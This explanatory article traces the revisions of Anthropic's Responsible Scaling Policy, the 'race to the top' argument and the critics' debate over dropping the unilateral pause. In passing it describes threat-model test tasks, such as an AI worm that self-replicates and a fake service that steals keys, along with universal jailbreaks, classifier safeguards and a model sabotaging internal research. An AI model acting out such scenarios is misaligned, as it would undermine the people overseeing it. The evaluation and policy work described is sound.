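# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: its revisions and the "race to the top" argument

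## What did Anthropic promise in 2023, and what is the "race to the top"?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the voluntary framework that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses to decide which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023 and has revised it many times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic has defended the policy partly by arguing that a company with good safety practices can push its rivals to match them, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "race to the top".

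AI safety rules have to cover models that nobody has built yet. Developers can predict fairly well that more computing power will make a model more capable, but they cannot predict when a particular ability will appear, and some abilities are dangerous. At the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Amodei asked governments to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of sprouting a rocket boost. Rules strict enough for the worst future model would stop harmless work now, while a general promise to be careful would not commit the company to any specific action.

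In 2023, Anthropic made an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". The idea came from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined an RSP as a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. METR hoped that both people who feared AI and people who thought it was too early to worry could accept this, since development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. METR acknowledged that this holds only if the tests are accurate.

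### Version 1.0

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It also set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. An ASL is a set of safeguards, but Anthropic also used the label for models, so an "ASL-3 model" is one whose abilities call for ASL-3 safeguards. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

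| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, here | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, a public description of the model, training to refuse harmful requests |
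| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights; states able to do so only at significant expense | Outside experts try to extract catastrophic help and fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained any ASL-3 model | Undecided | Undecided |

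Anthropic had to have the security measures ready before it trained a model of the given level, and had to meet the conditions for use before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not lower its level, because a thief could undo that with a little retraining. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-3 by what a model could do after extra work costing up to 1% of what its training had cost.

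Anthropic published a test for autonomy with five sample tasks, each of which would take a skilled person two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads an AI agent across almost undefended computers, and another was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the threshold. Anthropic had no such test for misuse yet because it was still working out with biosecurity experts which abilities mattered. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, though he called the tests extremely rough.

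A model can reach a dangerous level between two tests, so Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved, so a better algorithm counts as more compute. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

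Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The sixfold buffer sets the alarm at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just below the alarm, and the next test falls due at four times that, or 396. That test sets off the alarm, and compute can then grow by a factor of only about 1.5 (six divided by four) before it reaches 600. Anthropic did not publish that figure, but it is the margin left for finishing the tests while training continues. If a training run added compute at an even rate and would reach 600 units after 90 days, the margin would be about the last 30 days.

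The sixfold buffer was a design goal that Anthropic never showed it had met. In an October 2024 review, still posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it lacked the techniques to make confident ones.

If a test triggered and the next level's security was already in place, Anthropic would activate it and keep training. If the security wasn't in place, the company would stop training and study the model. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place. If the model had already reached that level, the company would lock down the weights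 at once and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards imminent global catastrophe. A footnote said that in judging how much risk a model added, Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as part of the background, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safeguards to keep up with one another. The company wrote that the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean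 it is acceptable for ours to".

Enforcement was internal. A Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, had to make sure the company kept its commitments and to report every quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), noting any deficiencies. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The board could change the policy after consulting the Trust.

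Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published the same month, described a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Their power is to elect directors, one of five at first and later three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees had a right to be consulted on the RSP but no veto over it. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, thought board approval was much better than nothing but wanted effective independent oversight.

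### The race to the top

In the 2023 version of the argument, the pause gives a company a commercial reason to solve a safety problem, because the company may not build a bigger model until it does. In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) hoped that if all the leading developers adopted such a rule, competition between them would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems". Six weeks later, at the UK summit, Amodei extended the idea to governments. Companies and countries would build on each other's frameworks, and governments would turn the best parts into compulsory testing and auditing.

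In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He said it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is an easy misreading of the phrase.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When Anthropic adopts a practice and a few candidates take a job there because of it, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens bit by bit and out of sight.

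This mechanism requires only that a rival want the same recruits, whereas the one in the 2023 announcement required rivals to bind themselves to the same rule before competition would do any good. It is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, he names neither the practices nor the companies, and being "more interested" does not mean adopting anything. It would also probably work best for practices that candidates can see and rivals can copy easily, which describes a published safety framework much better than a readiness to stop training.

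Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic had made the point about influence in 2023, when it wrote in its announcement of the Trust that its ability to foster a race to the top depended on being technically and commercially viable. On this reasoning, the company has a safety argument for staying near the front, and if it paused alone for a long time, it would lose some of the influence the strategy relies on.

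The race was one of four effects that Anthropic (2026), looking back in its announcement of version 3.0, said it had hoped the RSP would have:

- **An internal forcing function.** Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model. Amodei had told the summit much the same: a missed RSP deadline should directly affect Anthropic's ability to train models and ship products. He had spent 10–20% of his own time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder had spent half.
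- **A race to the top.** Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic credits the RSP with some success here.
- **More consensus about risks.** When a model crossed an important threshold, such as being able to support the production of a bioweapon from start to finish, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.
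- **Coordination with governments later on.** Some future safeguards, such as making models robust against misuse by states, looked difficult or impossible for one company. Anthropic hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

Anthropic could create the forcing function on its own, but everything else on the list depended on how rivals and governments responded. The duty to pause in version 1.0 applied whether or not they responded. If no help came and Anthropic could not build the safeguards alone, the policy as written would have required it to pause indefinitely.

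### The case for a government halt instead

Some of the policy's first critics wanted a government-backed halt from the start. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, ranked Anthropic's policy best among those he reviewed but judged none of them adequate. By default, a developer under an RSP keeps scaling until a test indicates danger, whereas Soares thought developers should not scale further unless they could show a real need to. He also asked what would happen if the careful companies stopped while smaller groups were close behind them. A company policy cannot settle that, and Soares wanted governments to monitor chips, set up independent risk assessments and aim for an indefinite pause.

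In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (2023) objected that Anthropic never stated how much risk it would accept. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, but Anthropic set no comparable number for ASL-3. Campos proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and argued that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-writer Gabe accused Amodei of using the RSP to make a moratorium look like the extreme end of an extreme position.

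The policy's defenders conceded much to its critics. METR edited its page in October 2023 to make clear that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, and Amodei told the summit that they were a prototype for it. Christiano agreed that a global, enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. Unlike the critics, he expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier to pass, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he believed the opposite. He had little evidence for this beyond his impression of what policy specialists thought, and the critics had no better evidence that RSPs would reduce the pressure on governments to regulate.

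Evan Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, tried to resolve the disagreement in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it. He said they should get companies to write that condition into their RSPs, and then get governments to make the RSPs mandatory. One reader replied that a company pausing until it believes things are safe still faces the competitive pressures that drive scaling, which discourage it from starting the pause and push it to end the pause early. Hubinger's plan addressed these pressures only once governments made RSPs mandatory.

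## Did the revisions of 2024 and 2025 weaken the policy?

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the 2026 rewrite, with version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, version 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. All three kept the duty to pause. Together they changed how the company decided that a model needed stronger safeguards, and what counted as having them. Anthropic lowered several requirements and raised others, and in version 2.0 it replaced most of the original policy's numbers with its own judgment.

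| Version | Requirements lowered | Requirements raised | Fixed rules replaced by judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | Early signs of self-replication no longer trigger ASL-3; full assessments every six months instead of three; ASL-2 security no longer covers distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) | New threshold for AI that automates AI research; a model counts as dangerous unless Anthropic can argue otherwise; written reports, with comments from staff and outside experts | The 50% pass mark on autonomy tasks; the sixfold buffer; the 1% rule for extra work on a model; the detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards |
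| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; ASL-4 security for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | None |
| 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer covers insiders with access to systems that handle the weights | None | None |

### Version 2.0: arguments instead of fixed tests

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a year of experience. It had reviewed its own compliance and found small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and skipped some standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking.

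The 2024 revision lengthened the gap between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that six months seemed fine for now but would make him uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous. He also noted that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, so a check after five and a half months could show that nothing was due, and the next might come at seven and a half.

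The larger change was to what triggers ASL-3. Under version 1.0, passing half of a set of autonomy tasks was enough. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's staff had to write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold. They had to map the most likely routes to harm and show by testing that the model lacked the necessary skills, even when researchers had a realistic attacker's resources. They also had to forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing. If they could not make the case, the company had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

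The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release, and they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it. When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it also announced that Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. From then on, the decision belonged to Amodei and Kaplan, who had both helped found the company that would earn money from the model.

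SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, objected that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post mostly agreed, but pointed out that the old policy had never really had precise thresholds either. Another exchange there supports this. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of treating its ASL-3 threshold as only an early warning when it tested Claude 3 Opus. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic denied it, and a third participant cited the text to show that the 50% mark applied to a whole class of tasks, of which the five Anthropic published were only a sample. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation.

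If careful readers could not agree on what the number measured, it gave outsiders less of a check on Anthropic than SaferAI's complaint implies. Still, they had a single figure to challenge. After version 2.0, someone who doubted the company's conclusion had to dispute a whole argument, usually from a published summary.

Anthropic also demoted the old autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint", having decided that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. A model that reached the checkpoint would get further tests, and the company would aim to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by then. The new threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) was much higher. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

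Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It estimated that in that period the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training a factor of 3, for a combined factor of about 35. Two years of such progress is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. Stein-Perlman showed that reaching this requires more than a doubling of research progress. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two factors combined must rise from 8.4 to about 290, which on a logarithmic scale is 2.7 times the old pace. He added that by the time anyone had observed a year of thousandfold progress, the current pace would already be faster. Anthropic's definition also counted projected increases, but this solves the delay only if the company projects them in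 time.

For ASL-3, Anthropic replaced the list of specific measures with goals, such as being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. Stein-Perlman first objected that a policy this general would do little good if a less careful company adopted it. That matters because Anthropic called the policy "exportable" and hoped others would copy it. Another commenter replied that the new text was more specific on an important point, because it named the attackers the company had to stop, from activist hackers to corporate spies. Stein-Perlman then changed his mind. He wrote that nobody yet knew which measures would work best, so committing to particular ones would waste resources, but that a strong version of the new approach needed outside auditors.

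Version 2.0 provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. An Anthropic employee argued in the same discussion that no third party could yet audit the substance. A member of METR's staff disagreed, saying the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity.

The rules on pausing became more flexible too. If a model needed ASL-3 and the safeguards were not ready, Amodei and Kaplan could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance", with no deadline for replacing them. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, which it expected to happen rarely. It would still pause training any model that was at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. A new footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a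 reckless rival crossed a threshold first.

### Version 2.1: new thresholds and a dropped promise

Version 2.1 split the AI R&D threshold in two, one for models that could replace an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Before the split, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for both capabilities and expected to need protection against state hackers as well, especially for dramatic acceleration. Version 2.1 made that stronger protection binding for dramatic acceleration by requiring ASL-4 security, which the table of thresholds in version 2.2 also lists. For models that could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic dropped the expectation and required only ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level.

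The other new threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not yet said what those were.

Anthropic also dropped a commitment from 2023. It had promised to define ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. It said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change may predate version 2.1. A reader of version 2.0 asked in October 2024 whether the requirement was gone, and Anthropic's list of changes for that version did not mention it.

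The journalist Garrison Lovely raised this issue in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted the correction but noted, correctly, that the detailed warning tests were still missing. Anthropic's reason for the change only partly answers his objection. A company that sets its tests early chooses them before it has a finished model it wants to sell, and a promise to reconsider the list later doesn't provide that protection.

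### Version 2.2: which insiders count?

Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.0 covered employees who might steal the weights, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded anyone who was either sophisticated or state-compromised, and it counted insiders as sophisticated if they had even temporary access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic did not publish how many employees had such access, so outsiders could not tell whether the exception covered a handful of people or much of the technical staff.

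Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the danger behind the CBRN threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft by one of a few employees. With a model that could replace a junior researcher, the company worried mainly that the model would sabotage work inside Anthropic, which it could do without being stolen.

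The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable for amateurs who want help with a weapon, as long as thieves do not pass the weights on. It is weaker for AI research, because a less careful developer could steal a model able to do a junior researcher's job and use it to speed up its own work. Version 2.2 required only ASL-3 security until models were close to causing dramatic acceleration. The standard also still had to protect against criminal groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. Lovely thought this a more significant retreat than the one he had written about.

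The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security would not have met the old standard when Opus 4 required it. No public evidence settles this. Anthropic could have relied on interim measures, or it could have met the old standard and found it too burdensome to maintain.

### What ASL-3 required in practice

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the step as precautionary. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. Kaplan was more direct in a *TIME* interview quoted by Lovely. Speaking of someone making a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, he said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

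The trigger came from the part of version 2.0 that critics had called vague. A company that has to argue that its model is safe must act when the argument fails, even if no test has shown the model to be dangerous. Anthropic had also begun preparing early. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

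For users, the main addition was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read what goes into and comes out of Opus 4 and block a narrow range of answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests, at first only about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and planned to repair its defences within days or weeks of finding one. The outside testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it knew how to fix them. The classifiers added moderately to the cost of running the model and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so vetted organisations could get exemptions.

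The company introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the access expired after a limited time. Anthropic also introduced a preliminary version of limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

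Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees, and reported 5.2%. A year earlier, according to a statement that Stein-Perlman quoted, it had said that around 8% worked on "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected this share to grow. The two counts may use different definitions, and a smaller share of a growing company can still be more people, but the published figures do not show that the company made an extra effort to meet its target.

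The policy also slightly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2025 that senior safety staff had warned Amodei in February, days before the planned release, that the model might help someone make a bioweapon. Staff offered to finish the tests in 72 hours without sleep. Amodei told them to take longer, and after almost a week they concluded that the model was still below ASL-3. Anthropic was closing an investment round at the time that valued the company at more than $60 billion, and Amodei called the delay "painful". The account relies heavily on Amodei, but together with the classifiers and the new controls it is decent evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The changes took days and cost some money, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have accepted a pause of months.

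The AI R&D threshold was harder to apply. In February 2026, with version 2.2 still in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

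## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone, and did it break its word?

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after its decision on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under the new version, the company no longer has to stop training or withhold a model just because the right safeguards are missing. It must delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish its safety goals and its reasoning about risk.

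### What version 3.0 removed and added

For each capability threshold in version 3.0, Anthropic listed the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do, and separately the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that could help amateurs make known biological or chemical weapons, the change is small, because Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that automates AI research. It recommends that a developer of such AI show that nobody, including a leading state's hackers and the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at roughly SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the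 research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, test its models' alignment, and get better at finding jailbreaks. Version 2.1 required ASL-4 security for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 commits the company to researching such protection but only recommends having it.

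Anthropic puts the safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls public goals and "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were fairly easy to meet, since launching a project doesn't require it to succeed. A harder goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The October roadmap also includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

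Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues in eight numbered claims that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which gives critics specific claims to dispute. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

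"Highly capable" means, roughly, that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The term also matters in Appendix A, which contains the commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
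| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

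The table leaves out the case that worried people most in 2023, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The burden of proof has also moved. Anthropic used to have to argue that its model was safe, but the duties in Appendix A apply only once it has good evidence about its rivals.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold behind "highly capable", based on what it expected from future models. Whether it must then delay under the first situation depends mainly on how close its rivals are. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month earlier, Anthropic had said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Exploiting flaws is only one skill, but the near match makes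 "clear evidence" of a safe lead less likely.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do together. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without any, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this "could result in a world that is less safe", and added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

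Jared Kaplan told *TIME* in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three further reasons. One was that its tests were much less clear than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. With such uncertain findings, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

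This explains why the thresholds failed to win support from anyone else, but it is a weak reason to drop the promise to pause, because version 2.0 already required Anthropic to assume a model had crossed a threshold when results were unclear, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly. California, New York and the EU had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but discussions of safety had made little progress at the US federal level, where policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

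Anthropic's last reason was that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's highest security level, SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers and which RAND judged "currently not possible". But Anthropic's own recommendations for the most dangerous models call for something close to SL4, and it had never fully defined ASL-4 or ASL-5. Anthropic may be right that it could not reach even SL4 alone, but RAND's judgment about SL5 doesn't establish that.

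Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found a quiet dilution harder to notice. In November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

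### Would a pause by one company backfire?

An example with invented numbers shows when the collective action argument holds. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 point of catastrophic risk and a careless one adds 4, for a total of 5. If the careful developer pauses, its 1 point disappears. The pause raises total risk only if the careless developer's risk then rises by more than 1 point.

The careless developer's risk might rise because the careful developer produces less safety research, has less influence on laws and industry norms, and loses customers to its rival. But the pause might also lower that risk by leading the rival to slow down or a government to step in. If the lost research and influence add 1.5 points and the restraint removes 0.8, the careless developer's risk rises from 4 to 4.7. The total risk still falls from 5 to 4.7, so the pause is worth it.

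The example assumes that the two risks are separate, but in practice they may overlap. Someone who cannot get help with a weapon from the careful developer may get it from the careless one. Overlap makes a company's marginal risk, which is what its models add to the danger that other developers' models would pose anyway, smaller than its absolute risk, which is the total risk its models pose whatever others do. If the careful developer's absolute risk is 1 point but its marginal risk is 0.2, a pause increases total risk if it raises the rival's risk by more than 0.2.

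Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company's pause would achieve. But if five companies sell interchangeable models, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change almost nothing, so all five continue developing them. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in version 1.0 of the policy.

There is little evidence about the size of any of these quantities:

- **The careful developer's own risk.** Anthropic assesses this in its Risk Reports. In the first one, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, although METR had seen some non-public material as well.
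- **The harm from lost research and influence.** Anthropic gave no estimate in the policy or the announcement. The research it has already published would remain available during a pause, and its staff could keep studying existing models.
- **The restraint a pause would inspire.** Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and that some companies have added filters against bioweapons like its own. These are much cheaper to copy than a pause.

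The evidence that rivals imitate Anthropic is a reason for it to pause as well as a reason to keep going. The more influence Anthropic has over its rivals, the more it would lose by falling behind, but the more its decision to pause would also affect them.

The collective action argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause than against a short one. A leading company would probably lose little of its position by pausing for a few weeks, but it could lose most of its influence by pausing for a year. Anthropic could have kept a commitment to pause for a fixed period and then review what its rivals were doing, but it did not discuss this option in its announcement.

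Anthropic added a check on reasoning based on marginal risk. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. It did not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role, and the executives who want to go ahead will probably judge that first.

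### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the promise always had exceptions. An emergency clause in version 1.0 allowed "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", though only in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0 gave Anthropic more freedom to relax its safeguards. The company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If Anthropic lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

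Holden Karnofsky (2026) relied on this history in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic, had pushed for the change for about a year, and was giving his own views. He wrote that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

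His concession matters because the company had encouraged that reading. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year, he had probably started before that version came out. In version 3.0, Anthropic said it had earlier committed to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes it hard to argue that the promise had always depended on what rivals did.

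Anthropic amended the policy before reaching the levels at which keeping the promise would have become a burden. It did not rely on the exceptions, and it did not announce an emergency or name a reckless developer that had crossed a threshold.

Critics also say that they relied on what the company and its staff had told them. The clearest example is the title of the defence of the policy that Evan Hubinger published in 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected other statements by Anthropic's leaders that its author considered misleading, including some previously unreported details of promises. Outsiders can't easily check private assurances, but the charge doesn't depend on them, because the company's published words were clear enough.

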